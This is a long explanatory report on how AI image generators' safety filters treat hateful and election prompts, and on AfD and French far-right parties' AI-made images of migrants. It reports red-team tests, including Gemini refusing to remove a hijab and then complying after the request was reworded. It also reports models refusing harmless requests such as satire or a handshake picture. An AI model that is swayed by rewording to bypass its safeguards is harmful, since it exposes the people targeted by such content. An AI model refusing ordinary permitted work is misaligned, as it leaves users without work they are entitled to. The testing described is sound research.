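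### How a rule becomes a filter

A company that runs the generator on its own servers has more ways to refuse a request. Google Cloud, which sells software developers access to Gemini's image models, says in its documentation that a request can fail at three points. The model may decline and return a sentence instead of a picture, a filter may block the prompt before the model draws anything, or another filter may block the finished picture. The developer's software receives a code that shows the category of blocked content. "Hate" has separate codes for prompts and pictures, while "toxic" and "vulgar" exist only for text.

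OpenAI's checks, described in the first section, are arranged in much the same way, with an additional check for edits. OpenAI analyses an uploaded photograph and the requested change together, because a photograph of a woman and an instruction about clothes may be harmless on their own but harmful together.

These filters follow more detailed rules than the ones the public can read. OpenAI's usage policies have no general hate clause, yet the company tested ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026 on categories called "Hate" and "Political". The model's system card doesn't define either. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated judge sorted the results. Of the hate prompts, 87.7 per cent ended in a harmless picture, 11.9 per cent were blocked and 0.36 per cent would have given the user a forbidden picture. The figures for political prompts were 90.4, 9.2 and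 0.35 per cent.

The percentages are consistent with about 280 prompts per category, which would mean that one forbidden picture got through in each. The previous version, Images 2.0, also let through one hateful picture, and about three political ones. Differences that small don't show which version is safer, and OpenAI reports that none of them is statistically significant.

The blocking rate changed more clearly. Images 2.0 blocked 16.9 per cent of the hate prompts, five points more than its successor, which more often produced a picture that the judge accepted in response to a hateful request. Users will probably find this less annoying than a refusal. Whether it is also safer depends on how accurate the judge is, and OpenAI warns that its automated labels may contain errors. The company has since added a card for Images 2.6 to its *Deployment safety* page.

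All the prompts in this test aimed at forbidden pictures, so the results cannot show how often the filters block harmless ones. OpenAI measured both errors when it introduced image generation in GPT-4o in 2025, using conversations based on outside testers' attempts to break the rules. With filters only on prompts and finished pictures, the system produced something forbidden in 4.5 per cent of cases and refused acceptable requests in 5.9 per cent. When OpenAI also let the chatbot refuse requests, forbidden results fell to 2.9 per cent and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 per cent. These were difficult conversations, so ordinary users would encounter both errors less often, but every company that adds a safeguard faces this kind of trade-off.

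### What the filters cannot see

All these checks examine the picture, the prompt or both together. The filters can also check a slogan that the user asks for inside the picture, but not one that a designer adds afterwards, as designers normally do.

The AfD's image shows a grinning man with a wad of cash. Without the headline, he could be a lottery winner or a shopkeeper. The headline adds a nationality and a source for the money, and the picture then seems to prove the claim.

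A company could stop such posters only by refusing ordinary pictures, including smiling men with money and crowds on country roads. A refugee charity might want a picture of such a crowd as much as a party that demands closed borders would. Nearly all the people refused would have had no bad intentions.

A ban on campaigning has the same weakness, since a picture of a crowd has no party logo when it is generated. Companies can more easily spot an unusual number of similar requests from one account, which may be one reason OpenAI defines campaigning by scale. They can also act against accounts after they break the rules. Google uses automated systems and human reviewers, and people who repeatedly break its rules may lose access to its AI products or to their Google account. The examples of misuse on its help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, include fraud, invasions of privacy and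 child abuse, but not hatred.

### Tests with hateful requests

Outside organisations have tested whether the filters catch obviously hateful requests. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, gave the same 50 prompts to four video generators between August and October 2025. Every prompt used a term common among extremists or referred to their symbols, groups or heroes, according to ADL's *Innovative AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic, Hateful and Violent Outputs*. OpenAI's Sora 2 refused 30 of the 50, Google's Veo 3 refused 10, Character-3, from the start-up Hedra, refused 2, and OpenAI's older Sora 1 refused none.

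Together, the four products refused 42 of 200 requests. All four made a video based on the myth that Jews control the weather. Three made one based on the medieval lie that Jews consume blood, but Sora 2 refused. Hedra told JNS, a Jewish news agency, that it bans people who try to get round its safeguards and keeps re-evaluating the outside firms that moderate for it.

Some of Sora 2's lead may come from OpenAI fixing requests that it already knew about. ADL had shared several of its prompts with OpenAI after an earlier test of Sora, and Sora 2 refused these. The result is also mostly of historical interest for OpenAI's customers, because the company shut the Sora product in April 2026 (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026).

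OpenAI's own failure rate on hate prompts, 0.36 per cent, is hard to compare with the 40 per cent that ADL's figures give for Sora 2. The products and prompts are different, and some of the prompts use references that few engineers would recognise. OpenAI also counts a harmless picture as a success, whereas ADL expects a refusal and reports how often a product made any video at all. ADL does note that the videos matched the prompts to varying degrees.

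Most of ADL's prompts were about Jews, Nazism or mass murderers. In *Re-generating hate* (2026), the experiment closest to the pictures of migrants, Crichton and Torres used commercial image models to recreate extremist images that had circulated on Telegram and X around the Dublin riots of 2023 and the unrest after the Southport murders in 2024. The new versions often lost the most explicit markers of hatred but kept the underlying bias, sometimes in another form. This was a short media experiment that did not measure rates, but it suggests how a filter can meet its own standard and still let through a usable poster. If the slur disappears but the menacing crowd stays, an automated judge may well rate the picture safe.

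*A Safety Report* (2026) points to a similar gap. It tested the output of Google's Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, against categories drawn from regulations. Google's model complied in 66 per cent of cases and ByteDance's in 58 per cent. Both reliably suppressed nudity, which is visible in the picture itself, but did badly on violations that depend on meaning or legal context, including "political subversion". The scores are not a simple measure of safety, because what one country prosecutes as subversion is ordinary opposition in another.

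### Taking off a headscarf

Some requests are hostile to a religious group without using any hateful word. In autumn 2026 Julien Odoul, a member of the French parliament for the far-right National Rally, posted an altered photograph of a real Muslim woman on X. The original showed her crossing a street in a hijab and a long dress, but in Odoul's version her hair and arms were bare, and the caption read "LIBERTÉ FRANÇAISE" (French liberty). Nobody knows which software he used, or whether he used AI.

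The Guardian then tested whether chatbots would do the same to an AI-generated woman, and published the results on 1 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026), ChatGPT and Grok removed the headscarf on request. Gemini at first refused, saying it could not alter someone's appearance without consent, but complied after the reporters reworded the request. Anthropic's Claude, which doesn't generate images, replied that it would not make such an edit. All four companies declined to comment. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that some requests to take off the woman's dress failed.

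The difference comes from how companies write their rules. All six have detailed bans on sexual images of real people, but none of their rules mention religious dress. Most software engineers would not consider a picture of a woman with uncovered hair sexual, but a woman who wears a hijab for religious reasons may find the edit a humiliating exposure. A ban on edits without consent would cover Odoul's picture. OpenAI had one in July 2025, when *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) prohibited editing images of real people without their explicit consent. OpenAI's current usage policies are narrower on this point and mention only uses of a likeness that could "confuse authenticity".

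There is a case for allowing the edit. People change the clothes in pictures for many reasons, the woman in the test didn't exist, and some Muslim women who have stopped wearing the hijab might want to make this change to an old photograph of themselves. A filter cannot distinguish their requests from Odoul's. But the Guardian's test suggests that Gemini's refusal had little to do with such reasoning, since rewording the request reversed it.

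### Tests with election requests

Researchers began testing election pictures before pictures of migrants, and have mostly used American politicians. In the best-known early test, now dated, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, ran 40 prompts about the coming US election in March 2024 on each of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio, which used Stability AI's models. CCDH's *Fake Image Factories* reports that 41 per cent of the 160 attempts produced election disinformation, such as pictures that could support false claims of fraud. Midjourney had the highest rate, at 65 per cent. Later that year CCDH tested Grok and got convincing pictures of Kamala Harris taking drugs and of Donald Trump ill in bed, according to The Independent's *X’s AI tool Grok lacks effective guardrails preventing election disinformation*.

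Midjourney responded to the pressure by blocking all pictures of Joe Biden and Trump. PBS reported that its founder, David Holz, told users he didn't care much about political speech but didn't want to spend all his time policing it. Small companies like simple bans because they take less time to enforce.

By late 2025, most companies had loosened their restrictions on images of public figures, which neither Google nor OpenAI had allowed a year earlier. For CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025), the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six generators to place fifteen public figures at a protest. Grok allowed all of them, Meta's AI refused only Taylor Swift, and ChatGPT allowed about half. Gemini had been among the strictest until an update that October, after which it made realistic pictures of Biden, Trump and Musk. Only Sora was still highly restricted.

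The trend seems to have continued. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, repeated tests that the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, had run on six image generators in the spring. Only one company had made real safety improvements by October, shortly before the US midterm elections.

These tests are about deception, which is not the problem with most pictures of migrants. A fake photograph of ballots in a dumpster is harmful because people may believe it. Few viewers mistake a glossy AI picture of an endless column of migrants for a news photograph, and a product could pass every election test and still draw such pictures on request.

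### The complaint of too much refusal

Nearly all these tests reward refusal, so a product that refused everything would get a perfect score on them. Users complain that the products refuse too much. After Midjourney tightened its filter in 2024, GZERO, a news outlet on world politics, asked it for a picture of Biden and Trump shaking hands and got a message that the prompt probably broke the rules. A few weeks earlier, Google's Gemini had refused harmless requests.

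Such refusals can hurt the groups the filters are supposed to protect. A museum explaining how Nazi propaganda worked, or an anti-racist group mocking a stereotype, has to show the thing it criticises. Google's exceptions for educational and artistic uses exist for this reason. When it added them to its policy in December 2024, Google said the update did not change how it enforced its rules. But an automated filter checks only the prompt and the picture, which don't reliably show whether the user is a museum.

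OpenAI loosened its rules in March 2025, when it introduced image generation in GPT-4o. It began allowing pictures of public figures, who can opt out by filling in a form, and hate symbols such as swastikas in educational or neutral contexts. Joanne Jang, who then led the company's work on model behaviour, wrote that "AI lab employees should not be the arbiters" of what people may create. This is a serious argument, because a handful of companies make the most popular generators, nobody elected their staff, and the rules they write in California apply to a satirist in Prague. Political pressure was another reason for the change. The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, described the pressure on AI companies at the time to be "less woke".

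The usual reply to the charge of censorship is that a user who is refused can still draw the picture, hire an illustrator or run an open-weight model at home. But these alternatives also weaken the case for refusing, because a party with a designer and a budget can use them more easily than a private person can. Filters probably have the most effect on people who post on impulse and on amateurs without other tools, and some of those amateurs are satirists.

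One of them is the columnist Jan Bryxí, who asked five AI models for a picture of Elon Musk with a damaged prefrontal cortex, a brain region that some researchers link to antisocial behaviour. All five refused. In *AI-Dictatorship*, Bryxí (2026) concedes that the models were right to point out that Musk very likely has no such disorder, but complains that they would not engage with the joke at all, and contrasts them with the brutal satire of the French magazine Charlie Hebdo. A cautious company could defend the refusal because the picture attributes a medical condition to a living person, though cartoonists have been doing that to politicians for centuries.

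OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 have a category called "Other" for things its safeguards should catch. Examples include fabricated images of real people, attempts to trick the filters, and religious satire, which would cover Charlie Hebdo's cartoons of Muhammad.

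## Germany: the AfD's images of migrants and of an ideal Germany

The AfD has used image generators far more than any of Germany's other larger parties. Economists and journalists founded the party in 2013 to oppose the euro, and it soon turned against immigration. In the federal election of February 2025 it doubled its share of the vote to about a fifth and came second. That month the Institute for Strategic Dialogue published the report by Hiller and Maristany de las Casas, which is still the most detailed account of AI-made images from the AfD and the far right around it.

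### How the researchers found 883 posts

The collection covers 92 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube, with posts from 13 April 2023 to 18 November 2024. The researchers searched by hand, starting from a list of official AfD accounts and far-right communities. TikTok had banned the federal party's account in May 2022, so on that platform they relied on recommendations from the app's "For You" page.

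A post entered the collection if it showed at least one sign of AI, or if the detection service TrueMedia reported "substantial evidence of manipulation". One listed sign was an unlikely scene, such as government ministers living on the street. Designers can also make such scenes with ordinary photo software, so the collection may contain some pictures that were not AI-generated.

Detection services can disagree widely about whether an image is AI-generated. For *A new face of political advertising?*, a study of the 2025 campaign on Instagram, Geise, Luther and colleagues (2025) ran suspect images through two of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means certainly AI, one service gave a median score of 0.77 and the other 0.02. The researchers discarded both results and relied on human coders.

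The 883 posts are not a representative sample. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas aimed for about 200 posts per platform but found only 85 on YouTube. On Facebook, Instagram and X, they took about half of the posts from the AfD. The collection therefore shows what kinds of images were in circulation, but not which platform carries the most AI images or who publishes the most.

Between May and October 2024, 23 per cent of all posts by AfD accounts on X contained AI-generated material, as did 19 per cent on Instagram and 17 per cent on Facebook. The researchers' report describes these accounts once as those of the party and its politicians, and once as the main party accounts only, so it's uncertain how far down the party the practice reached. The other two columns of the table cover only the AI posts the researchers collected, from all far-right accounts.

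| Platform | AfD posts with AI material | Collected posts that attack migrants | Collected posts with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 23% | 23% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 19% | 38% | 2% |
| Facebook | 17% | 41% | 3% |
| YouTube | not counted | 27% | 0% |
| TikTok | not counted | 13% | 14% |

### Crime, welfare and deportation

The researchers sorted the posts by their main message. Three types of post attack migrants, by blaming them for crime, accusing them of exploiting the welfare system or calling for remigration, and together they make up 28 per cent of the collection. Attacks on politicians, the EU and mainstream parties make up another 15 per cent.

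The crime posts mostly concern knives and sexual violence. One that the AfD published on X shows a stern dark-skinned man looking at the viewer. Its headline quotes Berlin's police chief, Barbara Slowik, as saying that knife violence is "young, masculine and non-German". The party can say that it is only reporting an official's words, but the generated face ties "non-German" to skin colour. In German police statistics, the term covers all suspects without German citizenship, including Poles and Italians.

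The posts about welfare show dark-skinned people receiving large sums of cash in an unemployment office or enjoying life without work. In a TikTok picture, several of them laugh at a laptop, and the text has them mocking Chancellor Olaf Scholz for telling Germans that migrants would come to work. Other pictures show elderly white Germans collecting bottles in the street for the deposit. Together, the pictures suggest that pensioners are poor because the state pays migrants, a claim that would need figures from the federal budget to support it.

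The remigration posts are often jokes. One shows a man of colour in an aeroplane seat, with the question of what rhymes with the insult "Talahon" and the answer "remigration". The picture doesn't show him doing anything wrong or indicate whether he has a German passport. AfD leaders have said that their plans do not cover German citizens, but the picture presents people as deportable because of their looks, regardless of citizenship.

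### The ideal German

The most common message in the collection was praise for blond, blue-eyed Germans. The pictures show muscular, tough men, and women who are either looking after families or sexualised. The accompanying text often presents immigrants as a danger to the women. Meta's Oversight Board later considered a German picture that shows the same kind of woman and a stop sign.

Such pictures can exclude people without showing migrants. According to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, Maximilian Krah, the AfD's lead candidate in the 2024 European election, used one of a man in lederhosen with the slogan "we want to be German and free" and another of a nationalist parade of only white men. A third showed a smiling white mechanic and the words "Training instead of mass migration". The mechanic's picture is not hostile, but the caption presents him as an alternative to immigrants,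 implying that Germany could not train both.

The AfD branch in Esslingen, near Stuttgart, also timed a post to the calendar. During Ramadan in 2024 it posted an AI-made picture of white people at a pig roast, with the caption "The feast of enjoyment". The message depended on the date, so an image company's filter would have detected only a barbecue.

In other cases the party shows the two groups side by side. DW's *Fact check* (2024) describes a video by the AfD in Brandenburg that shows a blond, blue-eyed man studying his ballot paper, then a group of veiled women walking down a street. A similar video drew almost 900,000 views. According to Connecticut Public's radio report, the party's Brandenburg advertisements place Middle Eastern-looking people in the shadows.

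### Who makes the images

The first known example appeared on the Facebook page of Norbert Kleinwächter, an AfD member of the federal parliament, in August 2022, the month Stable Diffusion became publicly available. German media took notice in March 2023, when he posted an AI-generated picture that portrayed migrants as a public threat. Most of the AfD's posts in the collection came from his account and the party's main channel.

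The Center for the Study of Organized Hate counted 28 of Krah's TikTok videos with AI-generated thumbnails, the still pictures that users see before they play a video. Together the videos had more than 1.3 million views, an average of about 46,000 each. These are views of the videos, so they don't show how much the thumbnails contributed.

The AfD's local branch in the district of Göppingen recruited members with posts about fictitious party members with AI-generated portraits, according to the investigative outlet VSquare, which cites German press reports from April 2024.

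Hiller and Maristany de las Casas cite an investigation by the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which found that the AfD often had its AI material made by Tannwald Media, an agency that belongs to Alexander Kleine, a well-known figure on the German far right. The newspaper also found links between the agency and other pages that share far-right AI images. Some of what looks like spontaneous support from separate fan pages may therefore come from people who work for the party, though the links don't show how much.

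The party now also has its own tool, the Alternita platform. A company belonging to the AfD's federal executive built it, according to CORRECTIV's *Die Propaganda-KI der AfD*. The party planned to present it at its national congress in Erfurt in July 2026, and it was already in use on Alice Weidel's channels by then. The Irish Times' *AI software that generates ‘rage bait’ developed by Germany’s far-right AfD* (2026) also lists Anthropic's Claude among the models behind it.

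Three far-right publications use AI image generators to illustrate their articles and videos. The weekly *Junge Freiheit* has shown invented immigrants as criminals, and invented crowds demonstrating against immigration and for the AfD. *Compact*, which the interior minister banned in July 2024 before a court lifted the ban, has put threatening people of colour on the covers of its YouTube videos. *Deutschland Kurier*, a pro-AfD paper, regularly uses generated pictures for stories about crimes by foreigners. It was the first to share the picture with the slogan "Heimreise statt Einreise!". Its Facebook post got 88 shares, while a copy on an account with 81,000 followers got 279.

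*Compact* also announced that it had taken on an intern, Larissa Wagner. Hiller and Maristany de las Casas followed her and two other invented "influencers", all of whom fit the far right's image of the ideal German. Wagner's profile presents her as a 22-year-old Christian from Senftenberg in Brandenburg, and videos show her conducting interviews for the magazine. Sophia supports the AfD and the Kremlin. Lara is openly fictional. She is a 16-year-old character from a far-right novel, and her account promotes the book.

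The researchers think the profiles are meant to create a false intimacy, so that followers feel they know a young woman who happens to be afraid of going out at night. This has not worked well so far. Wagner's job at *Compact* brought her no more attention than the other two received, and some users mocked the profiles for being AI-generated. A few defended them, saying that only the message counts.

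### How far the images travelled

On Instagram, posts that showed migrants as criminals averaged more than 5,100 likes. On TikTok, calls for remigration averaged about 5,200. Posts that urged people to save Germany had the highest average, about 9,500 likes on TikTok.

Most of these posts got less engagement than the averages suggest, because a few successful posts raise the averages. The music videos portraying Muslims as murderous or abusive, among the most hateful in the collection, typically got between 10 and 500 likes and shares. Six of the 103 TikTok videos passed 10,000 likes, and all six asked viewers to support the AfD to save the country. On YouTube, two popular videos account for the high average for posts about migrants and welfare.

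Some of the reach came from organised sharing rather than the pictures. On X, far-right accounts post "networking tweets", which ask followers to like, comment on and repost them so that a hashtag trends. One had an AI-made picture of a blue train with the AfD logo. The most successful of these tweets got 6,600 likes and 2,500 reposts.

Hiller and Maristany de las Casas give no figures for the same accounts' posts without AI, so it is unclear from their report whether generated pictures did better than photographs would have. They observed that the hostile posts often drew hate speech in the comments against the group pictured, though photographs with the same headlines might have drawn it too.

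Only 4 per cent of the 883 posts carried a label disclosing the use of AI, and among the AfD's own posts less than 2 per cent did. When the party did disclose its use of AI, it usually did so in tiny letters at the edge of the picture instead of using the platform's label.

The researchers also reported 192 posts to Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and TikTok under the platforms' own rules. By 16 December 2024, no platform had removed, restricted or labelled any of these posts. Only TikTok replied, and it found no violation. Fifteen other posts on TikTok and one on Facebook disappeared during the study, but the researchers could not establish why.

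### The party's defence

AfD politicians are open about using image generators. Sandro Scheer, who chairs the Göppingen branch, discussed it with the regional broadcaster SWR. In June 2026 Ulrich Siegmund, the party's lead candidate in Saxony-Anhalt, presented his posters for the state election and said that AI had generated or altered the great majority of the pictures. He said they showed landscapes like those found almost everywhere in the state, and that the campaign was working "with very positive images", according to a news agency report in Die Zeit's *AfD-Wahlkampagne* (2026).

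There is a stronger defence of these images than the one these politicians offered. Parties have long hired models and illustrators, and the worried pensioner on an ordinary election poster is often an actor. Many of the AI pictures don't try to look real, which is why DW calls them "softfakes". A picture of an eagle or a sunrise over a field is no more dishonest when AI generates it than when a person paints it. TikTok's answer to the researchers also shows that it considered the reported posts, however unpleasant, to be political content that its rules allow.

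This defence works much better for the sunrise than for the invented party members of Göppingen. A portrait of a supporter is a testimonial, which has value only if a real person has decided to support the party. Geise and colleagues make the same objection to the friendly citizens in the AfD's 2025 campaign, who stand for ordinary voters but have no views. The defence doesn't help with the pictures of migrants either, because a viewer may know that the man with the cash is artificial and still think the picture portrays Syrians accurately.

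### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

Geise and colleagues examined everything that the main German parties and their youth organisations posted on Instagram in the six weeks before the federal election of 23 February 2025. Of 1,868 images, they classed 68 as AI-generated. The AfD published 39 of these, about half of the images on its account. None of the 68 carried a label, and nearly three quarters looked like photographs.

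The AfD's share is much higher than the 19 per cent for Instagram in 2024. The difference suggests that generated pictures had become routine for the federal party, but it does not measure growth, because the two studies counted different accounts.

Few of the images attacked migrants openly. The coders found only four "negative visual stereotypes" in the set, two of them from the AfD. The most frequent types were symbolic pictures and portraits of invented citizens. One AfD post promised viewers that they would be "finally free in your own country". Four may be an undercount, because the coders gave each picture a single type, and ten of the symbolic pictures also relied on stereotyping as a campaign strategy. The study also left out individual politicians and regional branches, which may be less careful than the party's main account.

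The AfD's tone on Facebook was darker. Democracy Reporting International's *The AfD on Facebook* analysed more than 53,000 posts from over 950 AfD accounts in the three months before the vote. The posts described a nation in crisis and a better Germany that began to decline in 2015, when the country took in large numbers of refugees. The organisation lists AI-generated propaganda among the party's methods. The generated pictures of blond families suit this story because they give nostalgic people an image of what they feel they have lost, even though the past never looked like that.

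The cheerful side of the AfD's imagery dominated its official campaign in Saxony-Anhalt. The state party alone planned to put up nearly 50,000 posters. Siegmund hoped to become the first AfD politician to lead a German state, and his daily TikTok clips showed beaming people, hugs and a house lit up in the national colours. In *Das falsche Lachen der Rechtsextremen*, an analysis for the research organisation CeMAS, Rokahr (2026) describes him as the friendly face of right-wing extremism and argues that the clips let viewers experience belonging as something joyful, which is harder to object to than a picture of a knife.

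Hostile material continued to appear, but much of it came from unidentified people. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI-Propaganda vor den Landtagswahlen* (2026) describes a YouTube video in which an AI-generated newsreader in a grey suit makes the invented claim that the established parties could rig the postal vote in Saxony-Anhalt against the AfD. Many similar videos defame politicians of other parties and openly advertise the AfD. Their makers may want to help the party, or only to earn advertising money from large audiences. Such German-language videos had hundreds of millions of views in total in 2025, far more than anything in the institute's collection.

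### Do the other parties lose by holding back?

In September 2026 the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* argued that the AfD profits from the other parties' fairness. ZeMKI's *Right-Wing AI-Generated Content in Politics and Election Campaigns* (2026), a summary by the University of Bremen's media research centre, quotes Stephanie Geise, who led the Instagram study. She said far-right parties have "fewer qualms about exploiting every possible means of communication". The centre says other parties benefit less from AI partly because they keep to ethical principles.

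There is good evidence that the AfD uses image generators more than its larger rivals, at least on Instagram. ZeMKI reports that Simon Kruschinski, a researcher at the GESIS institute, analysed about 69,000 AI-generated posts from the 2025 campaign and traced 7 per cent of them to AfD accounts. That total is hard to reconcile with the preliminary results of a tracker he helped to build, which had found only 73 AI posts, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The 69,000 may be all the posts he examined, not just the AI-generated ones, so the 7 per cent is weak evidence either way.

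It is more doubtful that the other parties hold back out of principle. The Christian Social Union (CSU), the conservative party that governs Bavaria, posted eight AI images on Instagram, and the Jusos, the youth wing of the Social Democrats (SPD), posted thirteen. The CSU and the left-populist BSW each published one of the four negative stereotypes. None of these organisations labelled its images as AI-generated.

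Money may explain part of the pattern, since a large party with photographers and real members willing to pose has less need of an image generator. Political scientists distinguish between equalisation, where a new technology helps small parties to catch up, and normalisation, where strong parties extend their lead. Kruschinski and Votta (2026), in *Party Equalization or Normalization Through Visual Generative AI*, apply the distinction to the 2025 election. The preliminary results from AlgoSoc favour equalisation, since smaller parties used AI in a larger proportion of their posts. DGAP, a foreign-policy think tank in Berlin, likewise found that small parties used AI in 2024 to make up for a lack of resources. According to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Christian Democrats, the parties that used it successfully that year included Volt, which is not a far-right party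 and campaigns for closer European integration.

Scruples probably do keep some parties from certain uses of AI. The monthly Blätter reports that before one Christmas, the federal AfD published an "Advent calendar" of 24 recordings in which AI imitated politicians' voices and gave answers the politicians had never given. But a party can refuse to do that and still use AI for a picture of a punctual train, as the Jusos did.

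The weakest part of the claim is that the AfD gains votes or attention from these images. Its lead on social media has other sources. Moraht (2026), in *AfD auf Tiktok*, interviewed the researcher Jakob Ohme, who linked the party's dominance on the platform during the Saxony-Anhalt campaign to its strategy and to the recommendation algorithms, which outsiders still find hard to study. Supporters also help a great deal by downloading the party's videos and uploading them again, partly to get round TikTok's ban.

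For the 2025 campaign, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Demokratie im Feed?* (2025) recorded what platforms showed to test users. TikTok suggested 312 different videos from official accounts of the Left Party, 229 from the AfD and 175 from the SPD. The Left led even though it used hardly any AI-generated images, at least on Instagram, where the five parties other than the AfD, CSU and BSW together accounted for only three. The hashtag #afd was still far ahead of other parties' hashtags, with 40 to 50 per cent of party-political posts, which is consistent with fans publishing much of the AfD's content.

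Other explanations fit the 2026 elections as well. Maurer (2026), in *AfD, SPD und Linke*, attributes the success of three very different parties to strong leading candidates and enormous reach on social media. Kruschinski, Jost and colleagues, in *Künstliche Intelligenz in politischen Kampagnen*, conclude that AI mostly reinforces the strategies that campaigns already have. The AfD relied on frequent, emotional pictures before it had image generators, so it gained more from easily made pictures than a party that campaigns with position papers. None of these studies compared similar posts with and without AI from the same accounts, which would be necessary to show that the other parties lose votes by holding back on AI.

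## France: two audits of party accounts, and Europe's labelling rules

The German studies counted different accounts at different times, so they can't show a trend. In France, AI Forensics, a non-profit that studies algorithms, has done nearly the same count twice. It checked the official accounts of French parties in May and June 2024, during the campaigns for the European Parliament and then the National Assembly, and again before the municipal elections of March 2026. EU law has required parties to label some AI-made pictures only since 2 August 2026, after all these elections.

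### The 2024 audit

*Artificial Elections* (Romano, Schueler and colleagues, 2024) examined what French parties and coalitions posted between 1 May and 28 June. It covered the parties' websites and up to one account per party on each of Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn, 138 accounts in all. Its list has 38 entries, but some organisations appear twice, such as the Greens under an old and a new name. Desmarais's Euronews article, *Far-right, including France's National Rally, use AI to support political messaging*, put the number of parties at 31.

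The investigators first searched by eye, using a written guide to the typical flaws of AI pictures. Three of them judged the suspect pictures independently and then discussed the borderline cases. They also ran the pictures through two detection tools, InVID and TrueMedia, and through Google Lens, which finds earlier copies of an image online. They counted a post only if every tool confirmed their suspicion. The rule for the German collection of 883 posts was much looser, so the two totals aren't comparable.

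Romano and colleagues found 51 posts, containing 25 different pictures, from five parties.

| Party | Posts | Platforms | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconquête (far right) | 33 | 11 each on Facebook, Instagram and X | Immigration, crime, free speech, the courts, farming, defeating Macron |
| Les Patriotes (for leaving the EU) | 9 | X | Opposition to the EU |
| National Rally (far right) | 7 | 5 on X, 1 each on Facebook and Instagram | Macron and the EU, blamed for immigration and other crises |
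| L'Alliance Rurale (rural interests) | 1 | Instagram | Angry farmers |
| Union of Democrats and Independents (centre right) | 1 | X | A theory about the next prime minister |

The real total may be 50, because the researchers' list includes one Reconquête Facebook post twice. No other party had a picture that met the standard.

Romano and colleagues didn't count how many of the pictures were about migrants. Desmarais reports that most of the French pictures conveyed a set of messages, with opposition to immigration listed first, but the sentence quoted from the audit describes only Reconquête's pictures for the European election. The audit does show that immigration was a main theme for Reconquête and the National Rally, which together published 40 of the 51 posts.

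Neither the parties nor the platforms had labelled any of these posts. The AfD did little better, labelling fewer than 2 per cent of its AI posts in the German collection.

The researchers consider their count conservative. They left out pictures they suspected were AI-made but couldn't prove were, and didn't look at candidates' personal accounts or fan pages. News coverage is an even narrower source. DGAP searched 482 news articles on the French elections, from January to 12 July 2024, and found 14 cases of AI use of any kind.

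### What the French pictures showed

The National Rally, the party of Marine Le Pen, built its European campaign partly around a website called "L'Europe sans eux" (Europe without them). "Them" meant Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the site collected signatures for petitions against their policies. According to DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections*, at least three of the petitions had AI-generated illustrations. They attacked the EU's "contempt for peoples", "massive immigration" and "promotion of the hijab". (DFRLab is a research unit of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

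Most of the campaign's AI pictures showed Macron and von der Leyen, not migrants. One had the slogan "La submersion migratoire, c'est eux!", roughly "The migrant flood is their doing!" The word "submersion" likens migrants to water covering a country, so the dehumanisation comes more from the caption than from the faces in the picture. The party can say that it is criticising two powerful politicians over a policy, which is a normal role for an opposition party.

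The campaign's hashtag had nearly 14,000 mentions and, by an analytics company's estimate, reached 4.12 million users on X. The campaign's most-viewed post there had just over 7,000 views, so the audience came from many small posts. That post, which was not about migrants, showed a soldier with a rifle in front of the EU flag and criticised the idea of a European army.

Reconquête used image generators far more. In 2024 its founder, the former television commentator Éric Zemmour, posted a video made up of AI-generated images that, according to EDMO, showed the supposed consequences of Macron's presidency: "mass immigration", "woke" ideology and unsafe streets. Like Alice Weidel's video about Germany, it leaves viewers to connect immigration with danger. Reconquête's posters had similar content, and one used the words "Stop à l'immigration massive", which also appeared on a poster from "Europe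 without them".

Les Patriotes instead reposted pictures made by its supporters, including several by an X user called FrexiToni. The Irish Examiner reported that other French posts on X showed people approaching a beach in boats. The far-right movement Reprenons le contrôle ("Let's take back control") posted an AI-generated image of von der Leyen wearing the EU flag as a hijab. The insult is aimed at her, but it works only if viewers already see a headscarf as shameful.

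None of the French parties answered Euronews's questions about the pictures. One argument in their defence is that they did nothing unusual. The National Rally had trained its candidates in AI since January 2024, and the training booklet suggested using it for campaign posters, according to Desmarais, who cites the broadcaster BFMTV. A second argument is that the pictures deceived nobody. Miazia Schueler of AI Forensics told Euronews that ordinary users could clearly see that AI had made many of them.

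Romano and colleagues call the pictures "deceitful" because they dramatise political problems, and they take the lack of critical comments under the posts as a sign that users are vulnerable to extremist messages. But users may have said nothing about the use of AI because it was obvious, which would weaken the second conclusion.

It is also hard to argue that the pictures won votes. Reconquête, the heaviest user, got about 5 per cent in the European election. The National Rally got 31.5 per cent and, according to the audit, stopped using AI pictures for the legislative election that followed. Valentin Châtelet, who wrote DFRLab's report, thought the effect on the results was difficult to know.

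### A voluntary promise

On 9 April 2024, ten Europe-wide political parties signed a code of conduct for the European election. They had negotiated it with Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. The parties promised not to use deceptive content that fakes or alters candidates, officials or others involved in the election. The same clause encourages watermarks and permits AI-generated content only when it is "clearly labelled".

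The clause is ambiguous. Its sentence about labels could cover all AI content, including a poster of invented migrants, or it could only supplement the ban on faking candidates and officials, in which case the poster wouldn't need a label because it shows neither. DFRLab and AI Forensics both take the broader view, which fits the wording better.

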